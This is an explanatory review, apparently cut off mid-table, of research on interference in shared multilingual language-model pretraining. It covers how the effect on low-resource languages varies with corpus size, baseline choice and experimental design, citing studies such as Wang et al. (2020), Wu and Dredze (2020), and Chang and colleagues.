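# Do low-resource languages lose from shared multilingual pretraining? The role of training corpus size

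## Shared multilingual models and how interference is measured

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that handles text in many languages, sometimes more than a thousand. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a large corpus. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some models predict each token from the ones before it, while others, called masked language models, fill in hidden tokens. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Developers track progress by measuring the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text held out of training and falls as predictions improve. They often fine-tune the model afterward, training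 it briefly on examples of one task.

All the languages in a shared multilingual model use the same parameters, so an update after a batch of Spanish text also changes the model's predictions for Swahili. The update may improve those predictions, without further training on Swahili, by capturing something the two languages have in common, such as a loanword. It may instead make them worse by disturbing parameters they depended on.

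To find out which effect is larger, researchers need a monolingual baseline, which is a comparable model trained only on the shared model's target-language text. The target language is the one whose performance is being measured, and the other languages in the shared model are its partner languages. Transfer is positive if performance on the target language is better in the shared model than in the baseline, and there is interference if it is worse.

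### Why developers put many languages in one model

Developers use shared multilingual models partly because one model is much cheaper to train and run than many separate ones. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) describe a Google translation system for 103 languages and point out that the number of separate models needed to translate between N languages grows with the square of N. For 103 languages, that would be 10,506 models, one per direction. A single shared model can cover every direction.

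The other reason is a shortage of text. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, introduced XLM-R, a masked language model for 100 languages. They estimated that a BERT-type model, the standard masked language model of the time, usually needs at least a few hundred mebibytes of text. Several languages in their web corpus have less, including Oromo, which has 8 million tokens, or about 100 mebibytes. The separate models they trained on the Swahili and Urdu Wikipedias performed about as well as a network with no pretraining. A shared model may be the only workable one for such languages, so it matters a good deal whether sharing also hurts performance.

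Coverage has grown a lot since then. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), an index of language resources, lists two models, Apertus and mmBERT, that each include more than 1,800 languages. Massoud and Ahmadi caution that such counts show only which languages were in the training data, not how much text each had or how well the model performs in it.

### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, but there is no agreed cutoff. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers closely and found definitions based on political standing, the number of speakers or trained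 linguists, the available data and tools, and how much say the community has. Even definitions based only on data use very different cutoffs. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2020) cites work that sets the cutoff at 10,000 labelled tokens for part-of-speech tagging, and other work that calls 350,000 labelled examples low-resource for text generation. It recommends treating resource levels as a spectrum and testing methods at several points along it.

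Studies of interference differ just as much in what they call low-resource. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, include Hindi, Telugu and Swahili, with Wikipedia corpora of 0.2 to 0.5 million sentences. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, use the term only for 1 million tokens and call 10 million "med-low". Assuming 20 to 30 tokens a sentence, the three Wikipedia corpora contain roughly 4 to 15 million tokens, so they would be closer to "med-low" than to "low".

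Swahili has 0.2 million sentences, perhaps 5 million tokens, in the Wikipedia corpus. It has 275 million tokens in the web corpus behind XLM-R, and Conneau and colleagues still call it low-resource. The same "low-resource" language can therefore have about fifty times more text in one study than in another. If the effect of sharing depends on the amount of text, two papers can correctly report opposite results for "low-resource languages".

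The label "low-resource" also doesn't always match how much data a language has in the experiment. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, gave each of 83 languages the same 1 million text samples, then grouped the results by whether a language is low-resource in the world at large. Any difference between the two groups therefore can't come from the amount of text in the experiment, and the researchers suggest that it comes from text quality. Other researchers instead use a small sample of a high-resource language such as French. This gives good control, because the same language is tested with both small and large amounts of data, but the French sample is still likely to be cleaner than web text in a language that has little text available.

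### The relative measure

A common way to express interference is the relative change in loss:

I = (baseline loss − shared-model loss) / baseline loss

*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for interference in translation, using a model trained on one language pair as the baseline. Alastruey and colleagues apply the same formula with monolingual baselines.

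Suppose a monolingual Swahili model has a loss of 4.00, and a shared model has a loss of 4.20 on Swahili. Then I = (4.00 − 4.20) / 4.00 = −0.05. The negative value means 5% interference. If the shared model's loss were 3.80, I would be +0.05, which is positive transfer. A difference of a few percent is larger than it sounds because loss is a logarithm. Measured in nats, a loss of 4.00 corresponds to guessing among about 55 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.20 to about 67.

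The formula only works if both models split the text into the same tokens. A vocabulary shared by a hundred languages tends to split a small language into more tokens, which changes the average error per token even if the model is equally good at the language. Chang and colleagues therefore keep the target language's tokenization the same across all models. Other papers avoid the problem by reporting task scores, though these also depend on fine-tuning.

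In *ATLAS*, a large study of how multilingual models scale, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measure transfer in tokens instead. They train a monolingual model on 42 billion tokens and record its loss. Then they count how many tokens a bilingual model, trained on half target and half partner text, needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, 42 billion of those are in the target language, so the partner has made no difference and the score is zero. The score is +0.5 if it needs 63 billion and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. The definition doubles the monolingual token count because only half of the bilingual model's tokens are in the target language. Without the doubling, that split alone would lower every bilingual model's score.

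### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Claims about interference rest on experiments of quite different designs. The table sets them out with invented figures.

| Comparison | Reference model reads | Model under test reads | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner text added | 100M target tokens | 100M target + 900M partner tokens | Total training grows tenfold |
| Fixed total budget | 100M target tokens | 10M target + 90M partner tokens | Target text falls by nine tenths |
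| Many languages against few | Text in 7 languages | Text in 100 languages | Often each language's share; there is no monolingual baseline |

Only the comparison with added partner text isolates interference, because both models train on the same target-language text. Under a fixed total budget, partner text takes the place of some target-language text. The loss on the target language would rise even if the partner text were then removed, because a model trained on 10 million tokens of a language will predict it less well than one trained on 100 million.

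Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, ran both designs with the same 1.1-billion-parameter model and got different answers. They varied the share of English in a mixture of 30 languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the average loss in the other languages held steady until English made up about 40% of the mixture, then rose. In the other design they kept 90 billion non-English tokens and added English on top, and the loss in the other languages stayed about the same even at 60% English. At that share the fixed-budget model had read 40 billion non-English tokens and its counterpart 90 billion. Most of the apparent harm from English was a shortage of everything else. (The result is an average, so it could hide harm to a small language, and the reference model was itself multilingual.)

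Several well-known results come from experiments with fixed training budgets. Alastruey and colleagues trained a model on every pair of their 83 languages and found interference in all cases but one, Bosnian paired with Croatian. But they trained every model, monolingual or bilingual, for 10,000 steps, so the bilingual models had fewer steps for the target language. In a separate experiment on adding languages, Longpre and colleagues compare models that read the same total number of tokens, divided evenly among the languages. With 25 billion tokens and 50 languages, each language would get half a billion, against 25 billion in its monolingual baseline. To account for this, they then fit an equation with separate terms for the number of languages and the amount of target text. Fixed-budget comparisons are useful to a developer who has a set amount of computing and must decide how to use it,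 but they leave open whether the languages interfere with one another.

Adding partner text also has a weakness, because the shared model trains for longer and a gain might come from the extra steps rather than the partner language. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) addresses this by using both designs. Its bilingual models train for 1,500 steps in English and 1,500 in another language. One English-only model trains for 1,500 steps, to match the exposure to English, and another for 3,000, to match the total. The paper measures how far English concepts shift inside the model, not the model's loss, so its result doesn't show whether bilingual training does harm. The size of the shift depended heavily on the design. When the bilingual and English-only models drew on the same English documents, the typical shift beyond ordinary variation between training runs was 0.16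 with English exposure matched and 0.53 with total steps matched.

Comparing a many-language model with a few-language one is the least direct test of interference. Suppose a language has a loss of 4.0 when trained alone, 3.6 in a model of seven languages and 3.8 in a model of a hundred. Researchers call the worsening from seven languages to a hundred, in a model of fixed size, the curse of multilinguality. The language still shows positive transfer, because its loss in the hundred-language model is lower than when it is trained alone.

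Some studies make this comparison carefully. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), on models that process images of text, held the data and computing per language fixed. Scores in the four original languages still fell on all five benchmarks as more languages were added, but a larger model more than made up the loss. Shaham and colleagues separated the number of partner languages from the amount of partner text, which usually increase together. They divided 15.2 million partner examples among one, four or fourteen languages. The number of languages made little difference to Spanish, except that having more helped slightly when Spanish had few examples. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026), which studies how models arrange meanings internally, also finds that the measured curse varies with data, computing and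 the method of evaluation.

### What researchers believed around 2020

Conneau and colleagues coined the term "curse of multilinguality". They trained models of one size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved performance, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, performance fell across all languages, and overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. They attributed the drop to dilution of the model's capacity, or how much it can learn, because each added language leaves less capacity for the rest. Widening the network brought the 30-language model level with the 7-language one, but recovered only part of the 100-language model's loss.

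This comparison set many languages against few and, as Shaham and colleagues note, did not control the total quantity of data. The same paper also compares a shared model with monolingual ones, and the results fit the idea that languages with little data gain from sharing while those with a lot lose. In the seven-language model trained on web text, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 71.2% in Swahili and from 65.1% to 66.9% in Urdu, but fell from 86.7% to 85.7% in English and from 79.5% to 74.8% in Chinese. However, the shared model was fine-tuned only on English examples, so the Chinese figure may reflect the fine-tuning as much as the pretraining. When it was fine-tuned on examples in all seven languages, it beat the monolingual models in every one.

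The largest body of evidence for the belief comes from translation. Arivazhagan and colleagues trained a shared model on 25 billion sentence pairs, with 35,000 to 2 billion per language, and compared it with a separate model for each language pair. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation; higher is better.

| Direction and model | 25 largest languages | 52 in the middle | 25 smallest |
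|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, separate models | 37.61 | 31.41 | 21.63 |
| Into English, shared, small languages boosted | 33.85 | 30.25 | 26.96 |
| From English, separate models | 29.34 | 17.50 | 11.72 |
| From English, shared, small languages boosted | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
| From English, shared, natural proportions | 28.63 | 15.11 | 6.24 |

The smallest languages gained more than 5 points in translation into English, and the largest lost nearly 4. Arivazhagan and colleagues attribute this to capacity too. A language with billions of examples could fill a whole model, so sharing one leaves it with too little capacity, while a language with a few tens of thousands of examples has far more to gain from what the model learns from other languages.

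In these figures, only the smallest quarter of languages gained, since those in the middle lost as well. The gains also depended on a higher sampling temperature, which gives small corpora more than their natural share of training. With natural proportions, the smallest languages scored 6.24 when translating from English, little more than half the score of separate models. This isn't clean evidence of interference, because a language with 35,000 pairs would then supply only about one training example in 700,000. But it suggested that a low-resource language could do worse in a shared model than in a separate one.

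The simpler view, that sharing helps low-resource languages and hurts high-resource ones, took hold. In 2020, Wang and colleagues reported that low-resource languages lose from sharing too, a finding they described as "contrary to previous belief".

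## Experiments in which low-resource languages lost from sharing

Wang and colleagues tested fairly directly whether languages with little text lose from sharing. For each of six languages, they trained one masked language model on that language alone and another on that language plus English, then compared the two models on tasks in that language.

### How the 2020 experiment worked

All the text came from Wikipedia. French, Russian and Arabic have large corpora, and Hindi, Telugu and Swahili are the low-resource languages. English, which is in every pair, has 44.6 million sentences, about 150 times as many as Telugu.

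Every model was a transformer with eight layers and, judging by its dimensions, about 40 million parameters. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the models small because the multilingual models then in use, though larger, divided their capacity among a hundred or more languages. In a small model, capacity is similarly limited with only two languages. Every model had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the bilingual models had to fit two languages into the space that a monolingual model used for one. All the models trained for 500,000 steps, with 512 text sequences in each step.

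Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples in the target language and tested it in that language on three tasks. These were entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations), part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on) and question answering (picking out the words in a passage that answer a question). The scores below are F1, which penalises both wrong and missed answers; 100 is perfect. Each cell gives the monolingual model's score first, then the score of the model also trained on English.

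| Target language | Sentences | Entity recognition | Part-of-speech tagging | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 16.2M | 88.0 → 86.5 | 76.2 → 75.8 | – |
| Russian | 13.1M | 87.8 → 84.2 | 96.7 → 93.2 | 63.1 → 58.2 |
| Arabic | 8.7M | 89.2 → 86.9 | 92.7 → 89.2 | 74.2 → 71.3 |
| Hindi | 0.5M | 89.1 → 88.3 | 97.0 → 95.2 | – |
| Telugu | 0.3M | 82.1 → 76.2 | 94.5 → 88.7 | 58.2 → 52.2 |
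| Swahili | 0.2M | 85.1 → 86.1 | – | 52.5 → 52.8 |

Telugu lost about 6 points on every task, more than any of the high-resource languages. In part-of-speech tagging, its distance from a perfect score doubled, from 5.5 points to 11.3. Hindi lost 0.8 and 1.8 points, and Swahili gained 1.0 and 0.3. The finding that low-resource languages also suffer interference therefore depends mostly on Telugu.

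Wang and colleagues found the same difference between Telugu and Swahili when they tested XLM, a 100-language model with 827 million parameters, about twenty times as many as their own models. The small monolingual Telugu model beat XLM on all three tasks, by 1.6 points in entity recognition, 2.3 in tagging and 2.8 in question answering. In Swahili, XLM beat the monolingual model by 1.2 points in entity recognition and 6.2 in question answering.

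Telugu lost much more than Swahili and Hindi. Corpus size can't explain this, because Telugu's corpus is larger than Swahili's and smaller than Hindi's. Wang and colleagues traced interference to conflicting updates and to parameters that serve only one of the languages. They found that adding Kannada, a relative of Telugu, as a third language made almost no difference.

### French and Russian with 100,000 sentences

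To isolate the effect of corpus size, Wang and colleagues cut the corpora of two high-resource languages, French and Russian, to 100,000 sentences each, a third of what Telugu has, and retrained both kinds of model.

| Language and task | Full corpus: alone → with English | 100,000 sentences: alone → with English |
|---|---|---|
| French, entity recognition | 88.0 → 86.5 | 81.7 → 83.2 |
| French, part-of-speech tagging | 76.2 → 75.8 | 68.5 → 71.4 |
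| Russian, entity recognition | 87.8 → 84.2 | 82.4 → 82.7 |
| Russian, part-of-speech tagging | 96.7 → 93.2 | 88.7 → 89.5 |
| Russian, question answering | 63.1 → 58.2 | 47.2 → 49.5 |

In all five comparisons in the table, the language lost from sharing with its full corpus and gained with the small one. Each comparison uses the same language and test for both corpus sizes, so the reversal must come from the amount of text or from something that changes with it. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a monolingual model overfits when trained on so little text.

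Adding a partner language recovered only a small part of the performance lost by cutting the target-language corpus. Cutting the French corpus lowered the monolingual model's entity recognition score by 6.3 points, and adding 44.6 million English sentences recovered 1.5 of them. In Russian question answering, the cut lowered the score by 15.9 points, and adding English recovered 2.3.

In the same models, changing the size of the partner language's corpus changed no English score by more than 0.4 points, across both partners and all tasks. For example, replacing 16.2 million French sentences with 100,000 moved English entity recognition from 78.6 to 78.4 and left tagging at 94.5. The choice of partner language mattered more, as English scored 78.6 in entity recognition when trained with French and 75.8 with Russian. The comparison includes no monolingual English model, so it doesn't measure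 how much English lost in total, but it suggests that adding a language with a small corpus can harm a high-resource language about as much as adding one with a large corpus.

In these results, the split between gains and losses almost matches the order of corpus size. The samples of 100,000 sentences gained from sharing, Swahili gained slightly with 200,000, and Telugu lost with 300,000, as did every language with more text. But larger corpora did not always bring larger losses. Telugu lost far more than French, which has over fifty times as much text. Six languages are too few to separate the effect of corpus size from the effects of other differences between the languages, which is why Chang and colleagues later varied corpus size in about 250 languages.

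*Regularization Advantages of Multilingual Neural Language Models for Low Resource Domains* (2019) had already found a similar crossover with an older type of network. It measures perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens a given loss corresponds to, so lower is better. With the smallest sample of Creole text, the multilingual model had a perplexity of 207, and the better of two monolingual models had 310. With six times as much text, that monolingual model had the lower perplexity, 121 compared with 126, and with the full corpus it had 108 compared with 117. The other, more basic monolingual model always had a higher perplexity than the multilingual one, so whether Creole lost from sharing depended on which monolingual model was the baseline.

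### Four languages that did better in multilingual BERT

The choice of baseline also matters for the main evidence that low-resource languages don't lose from sharing. In *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) found that multilingual BERT, a masked language model that covers 104 languages, performed badly in the languages with the smallest Wikipedias. They wanted to know whether sharing caused this. If so, a BERT model trained on one of those languages alone should do better.

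One experiment compared multilingual BERT with monolingual models for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba, whose Wikipedias range from 2.9 million sentences down to 0.1 million. Each language had four monolingual models: a standard one with 12 layers and a vocabulary of 30,000, one with half the layers, one with a vocabulary of 10,000, and one trained on shorter sequences in larger batches. In the table, the first number is the best monolingual score and the second is multilingual BERT's. Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

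| Target language | Sentences | Entity recognition (F1) | Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | Parsing (labelled accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 2.9M | 93.4 → 93.9 | 95.8 → 95.7 | 74.2 → 77.8 |
| Afrikaans | 2.3M | 91.8 → 93.4 | 98.0 → 98.3 | 80.8 → 83.2 |
| Mongolian | 0.8M | 58.9 → 64.7 | – | – |
| Yoruba | 0.1M | 80.2 → 80.5 | – | – |

Multilingual BERT won seven of the eight comparisons, some by tiny margins. The Yoruba result depends heavily on the settings. The Yoruba model with the small vocabulary scored 80.2, while the other three scored between 70.8 and 73.5. Multilingual BERT beat the best of these by 0.4 points. If Wu and Dredze had tested only the standard version, they would have reported that Yoruba gained 8 points from sharing.

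The comparison is also less controlled than the one with English pairs. Wu and Dredze trained each monolingual model on one graphics card for about 20 hours. The Latvian and Afrikaans models were still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap. More training would probably not have helped the Mongolian or Yoruba models, which had already begun to overfit.

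In a second experiment in the same paper, which is closer to a clean test of sharing, Wu and Dredze trained one bilingual model on Latvian and Lithuanian and another on Afrikaans and Dutch, with the same settings as the standard monolingual models. All six scores went up. Most of the gains were a few tenths of a point, but Afrikaans gained 1.0 point in entity recognition and 1.7 in parsing. Wu and Dredze paired each target language with a close relative, whereas Wang and colleagues paired Telugu with English.

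Monolingual BERT is also a weak baseline. In Mongolian and Yoruba entity recognition, multilingual BERT beat it but lost to an older system that didn't use BERT. The older system scored 76.4 against multilingual BERT's 64.7 in Mongolian, and 94.0 against 80.5 in Yoruba.

A standard BERT model may be too big for so little text. Gessler and Zeldes (2022), in *MicroBERT*, trained monolingual models with 1.3 million parameters, about 1% of the usual number, on corpora of 0.5 to 9 million tokens. Trained on plain text alone, these models beat multilingual BERT at parsing Uyghur by 61.3 to 46.3 and Ancient Greek by 79.0 to 72.3. A version about four times larger did no better on average. Multilingual BERT had never seen Uyghur or Ancient Greek, so these comparisons don't test interference. In the two languages it had seen, Tamil and Indonesian, it won by 7 and 4 points, but Gessler and Zeldes had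 deliberately cut the monolingual models' text in those languages to about 1.4 million tokens. Still, the results suggest that Wu and Dredze could have trained stronger monolingual models by making them much smaller than their six-layer ones.

The two 2020 papers have no target language in common, and corpus size doesn't explain why their results differ. Latvian, Afrikaans and Mongolian all have more sentences than Telugu, so by the pattern in Wang and colleagues' results they should have lost from sharing. They gained instead, but their training partners included close relatives or a hundred other languages, and the monolingual baselines may have been weak.

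### Objections to the Telugu result

The 40-million-parameter model is very small, and a larger one might have had room for both Telugu and English. Alastruey and colleagues repeated part of their pairwise experiment with 24-layer models and 20 million sentences per language. Greek, Burmese and Dutch still scored lower on two classification tasks when trained with a partner language than when trained alone. In the task of recognising what a user is asking for, Greek fell from 45.8% to between 39.9% and 43.3%, depending on the partner, and Burmese fell from 52.9% to between 49.9% and 51.1%. However, the bilingual models were again trained for fewer steps on the target language, and a language with 20 million sentences isn't short of text. The experiment shows that losses can persist in a deeper model, but it doesn't show whether a deeper model would have helped Telugu.

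A small model does not always produce a loss, either. In *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) trained models of just 17 million parameters on text of the kind children hear and read. For languages that each had the equivalent of 100 million English words, they compared monolingual models with bilingual models that were also trained on English. The bilingual models scored about the same on grammar tests, which check whether a model prefers a correct sentence to a slightly altered wrong one, and higher on several other tests. They did so after only five passes through each language's text, while the monolingual models had ten. If a shortage of parameters were enough to cause a loss like Telugu's, these models should have shown one.

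Three low-resource languages may be too few to support a general claim. Broader studies mostly agree with the Telugu result, but none is as well controlled. Among the 83 languages that Alastruey and colleagues tested, the low-resource ones lost more from having a partner language and also harmed their partners more. Jumelet and colleagues found that monolingual models generally did better on grammar than a shared model of 45 languages. The shared model did better in only four languages, all from the group with about 1 million words. Those exceptions are consistent with the result for the shortened French and Russian corpora, although the shared model was trained for one pass over its text and the monolingual models for ten passes over theirs.

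The widest comparison is *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), which covers models that people actually use. It introduced monolingual models for 350 languages, each with at most 125 million parameters. These models predicted text better than XGLM, a multilingual model with 4.5 billion parameters, in 60 of 102 languages. Their advantage was greatest where text was scarce, with average error 2% lower than XGLM's in languages with a gigabyte of text and 29% lower in those with around 100 megabytes. They also scored slightly higher on grammar than any of the six small multilingual models in the comparison, but scored only at or slightly above chance on reasoning tests.

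The monolingual and multilingual models were trained on different text, so sharing isn't the only possible cause of the difference. XGLM's corpus has only 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua and over 7,000 times as much Norwegian. Chang, Arnett and their colleagues gathered text from sources that specialise in particular languages, so some of their models were trained on more text in the target language than the multilingual ones were. These results show that speakers of many languages would get better text prediction from a small dedicated model than from a large shared one, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from interference.

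The shared vocabulary may have contributed to the loss, but it probably wasn't the main cause. With 32,000 tokens for two languages, the bilingual model may have to cut Telugu words into smaller pieces. But Alastruey and colleagues used the same tokenizer for every monolingual and bilingual model and still found losses in nearly every pair. Wang and colleagues also brought Telugu entity recognition back up from 76.2 to 81.2 by giving each language separate feed-forward layers while keeping the vocabulary shared.

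The entity recognition scores in both 2020 papers come from WikiAnn, a dataset that a program built from Wikipedia by carrying labels over from English through links between articles. Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, argue that a score on such data shows how well a model imitates the program rather than how well it finds names. Even in English, they found the phrase "Independently released" labelled as an organisation. In the Yoruba data, 2,285 of the 3,438 "sentences" consist only of a single name, as do 3,113 of 7,589 in Swahili. *Naamapadam* (2022), which introduces an alternative dataset for Indian languages, reports the same fault in WikiAnn, with Hindi examples that are just the names of stadiums and a railway station.

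This weakens some results much more than others. WikiAnn is the only evidence for Mongolian and Yoruba in Wu and Dredze's comparison, and it supplies the larger of Swahili's two small gains. Without it, Swahili's only gain from sharing is a negligible 0.3 points in question answering. Telugu's loss still holds, because it is just as large in tagging and question answering, which use different data.

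Telugu may also have had too little training in the bilingual model, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Both models had access to the same Telugu text and trained for 500,000 steps, but the bilingual model spent some of its steps on English. How many depends on the sampling temperature, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Telugu's share could have been anything from under 1%, its natural proportion, to nearly half. But Swahili has an even smaller corpus, so its share can't have been larger than Telugu's, and it didn't lose from sharing. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to explain Telugu's whole 6-point loss, but it could explain part of it if Telugu's share was near the low end.

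### Speech translation in four Ghanaian languages

Wang and colleagues also report results from only one run of each model. Results can vary between runs because the initial parameters and the order of the training examples are random. This variation is unlikely to explain a difference of 6 points on three separate tasks, but it could explain the small changes in Hindi and Swahili.

In *MGhana-ST*, Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate speech in Twi, Ga, Ewe and Fante into English text, first with a separate model for each language and then with one model for all four. Three of the four languages seemed to gain from sharing in the first run, but every gain disappeared when they repeated the training three times with different random seeds. The scores are BLEU, and the last two columns show the change from a language's own model to the shared one.

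| Language | Training audio | Separate model, mean of three runs | Shared model, mean of three runs | Change, first run | Change, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 6.2 hours | 18.79 | 18.85 | +1.68 | +0.06 |
| Ga | 2.5 hours | 35.25 | 35.76 | +2.95 | +0.51 |
| Ewe | 2.5 hours | 15.48 | 8.49 | −4.46 | −6.99 |
| Fante | 1.6 hours | 47.61 | 42.50 | +0.46 | −5.11 |

Scores for Twi and Ga varied much more across runs with separate models than with the shared one. Twi's standard deviation was 2.20 points with its own model and 0.07 with the shared model, so whether Twi appeared to lose or gain from sharing could depend on which run of the separate model was used. The losses in Ewe and Fante were well outside this variation, and a second measure of translation quality confirmed them.

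Acquaye and colleagues started from part of Whisper, a speech model already trained on 680,000 hours of audio in 99 languages, and trained it further on recordings paired with translations. Even the "separate" models contained parameters shaped by many languages. Because the experiment didn't test text pretraining, it provides little direct evidence about the Telugu result. Its one advantage over the 2020 comparison with English is that every model made 60 passes through its data, so a language got as much training on its own recordings in the shared model as it did alone.

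The loss in Ewe has two possible causes that the data can't fully separate. Ewe isn't closely related to the other three languages, and its recordings are of people describing images, while the others come from a separate collection of mostly words and short phrases about financial services. Ga neither gained nor lost, which is a partial check because its recordings come from the same collection as those in Twi and Fante, but it belongs to a different branch of languages.

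Fante's loss is harder to explain by distance or recording conditions. Fante is closely related to Twi, and its recordings come from the same collection. A model trained only on Twi scored 23.4 BLEU on Fante, while a model trained only on Ga scored 1.5. Fante should have had the most to gain from a shared model, but it lost 5 points. Acquaye and colleagues point out that it also had the least audio, about a quarter as much as Twi. They suggest, but did not test, that more of the shared model's capacity went to the languages with more data.

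## How the effect changes with the size of a language's corpus

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of corpus size on a much larger scale, training more than 10,000 models across 252 languages. They varied the amount of text in the target language, the amount of text in the partner languages, how similar the partners were to the target, and model size. On average, sharing slightly improved performance for languages with the least text and greatly reduced it for those with the most.

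### How the experiment worked

Chang and colleagues collected text in 1,572 languages but included only the 252 with at least 1.5 million tokens, enough for 1 million in training and 500,000 in testing. Their results for "low-resource" languages therefore don't cover the other 1,320, which had less text.

They trained on target corpora of four sizes. The last column below shows the target language's share of the training tokens, counting repeated passes, when its partner languages added 1 billion tokens.

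| Target corpus | Languages | Passes over the target corpus | Target language's share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M tokens | 252 | 20 | 2% |
| 10M tokens | 167 | 20 | 17% |
| 100M tokens | 48 | 10 | 50% |
| 1B tokens | 28 | 2 | 67% |

Chang and colleagues cut down the text of languages with large corpora, so that these languages also appear at every smaller size. French, for example, is one of the 28 languages at 1 billion tokens and one of the 252 at 1 million. This lets them test the same language at several sizes, as Wang and colleagues did with French and Russian. It also means that two thirds of the languages at 1 million tokens actually have at least ten times that much text.

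The partner text came from ten languages in equal amounts and totalled 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. For each target language, the partners were either the ten most similar languages or the ten least similar, judged by syntax, geography and shared vocabulary. Only the 48 languages with at least 100 million tokens could be partners. This excluded Telugu's relatives Kannada and Malayalam, leaving Tamil as its only available relative. Chang and colleagues expect that low-resource languages would have gained more if closer relatives had been available.

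A model reads its target corpus the same number of times whether or not partner text is added, and it reads the partner text once. This removes one objection to the Telugu result, that the bilingual model may have had too little training in Telugu. The results are also evidence against that objection, because the languages that gained were the ones that supplied only 2% of the training.

All the models predict each token from the ones before it. The monolingual models have 4.6, 11.6 or 29.5 million parameters, and their multilingual counterparts have 8.7, 19.8 or 45.8 million. The extra parameters are for a second vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, used for the partner languages. The other layers are the same size in both.

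Each target language keeps its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, in every model so that losses stay comparable. The ten partners share another. As a result, each multilingual model suits only one target language. Chang and colleagues calculated that separate tokenizers for all 252 languages would need 8.1 million vocabulary entries, and a billion parameters to store them even in the smallest model. Developers normally use a single tokenizer for all languages, which may also hurt small languages by splitting their text poorly. This experiment doesn't measure that effect.

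### Performance measured in tokens

Chang and colleagues begin with the probability that a model gives to the test text. They compare it with that of a reference model, the smallest monolingual one trained on 1 million tokens of the same language:

s = mean log₂ P(model) − mean log₂ P(reference)

The mean is over all tokens in the test text. A score of 1 means that the model typically gives the correct token twice the probability that the reference does.

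These scores are hard to interpret and hard to compare across model sizes, because the same rise in score takes more additional text in some models than in others. Chang and colleagues therefore convert them into an amount of text. For each language and model size, they fit a curve to the scores of the monolingual models:

s = c − a·x^(−b)

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training tokens, so it is 6 for a million and 9 for a billion. The numbers a, b and c set the curve's shape and height. To convert a multilingual model's score, they find the point where the curve reaches it:

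x = (a / (c − s))^(1/b)

Suppose a language has a = 50, b = 1 and c = 8.333 (invented values). A monolingual model trained on 1 million tokens scores 8.333 − 50/6 = 0. A multilingual model trained on the same tokens plus partner text scores 0.17. A monolingual model would reach that score at x = 50 / 8.163 = 6.125, which is about 1.33 million tokens (10^6.125). The partner text therefore improved the model about as much as 330,000 more tokens of the target language would have.

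An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), measured how much pretraining helps a model that is later fine-tuned on a small dataset. Its measure was the amount of data a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss when trained from scratch. The paper found that pretraining in effect multiplies the small dataset. The 1.33 in the example above is the same kind of multiplier.

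The conversion is much less certain for small languages. The curve has three unknowns, and only the 28 largest languages have results at all four corpus sizes. For the 85 languages with results only at 1 million tokens, Chang and colleagues take a and b from typical values among the 28 and move the curve up or down to fit, so its steepness comes from languages such as German and Japanese. That steepness determines whether a score of 0.17 corresponds to a third more text or a fifth more.

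To check the method, Chang and colleagues left out some monolingual models and estimated their corpus sizes from the remaining ones. The typical error was about a factor of two, which is much larger than a 33% gain. This test was harder than the main experiment because it required extrapolating at least tenfold beyond the data. In the main experiment, the curve always passes through the monolingual baseline, and most estimates are close to it. Errors in the curve also can't turn a gain into a loss, because a higher score always converts to more tokens. The 33% is therefore rough, but the direction of the effect is well supported.

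### Gains at 1 million tokens and losses at 1 billion

The average gain was largest with 1 million tokens of target-language text, when the biggest models also trained on 100 million tokens in similar languages. It was equivalent to having 33% more target-language text. With dissimilar partner languages the gain fell to 22%, and in the smallest models it was only 12%. Increasing the partner text to 1 billion tokens in similar languages reduced the gain in the biggest models to about 22%. Using 10 million partner tokens had almost no effect at any model size, perhaps because each partner language then supplied only 1 million.

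The next table shows how the effect of adding 1 billion partner tokens changed with the size of the target corpus.

| Target corpus | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 1M tokens | Small gain at best | Gain, like adding 22% more text |
| 10M tokens | Loss | No loss |
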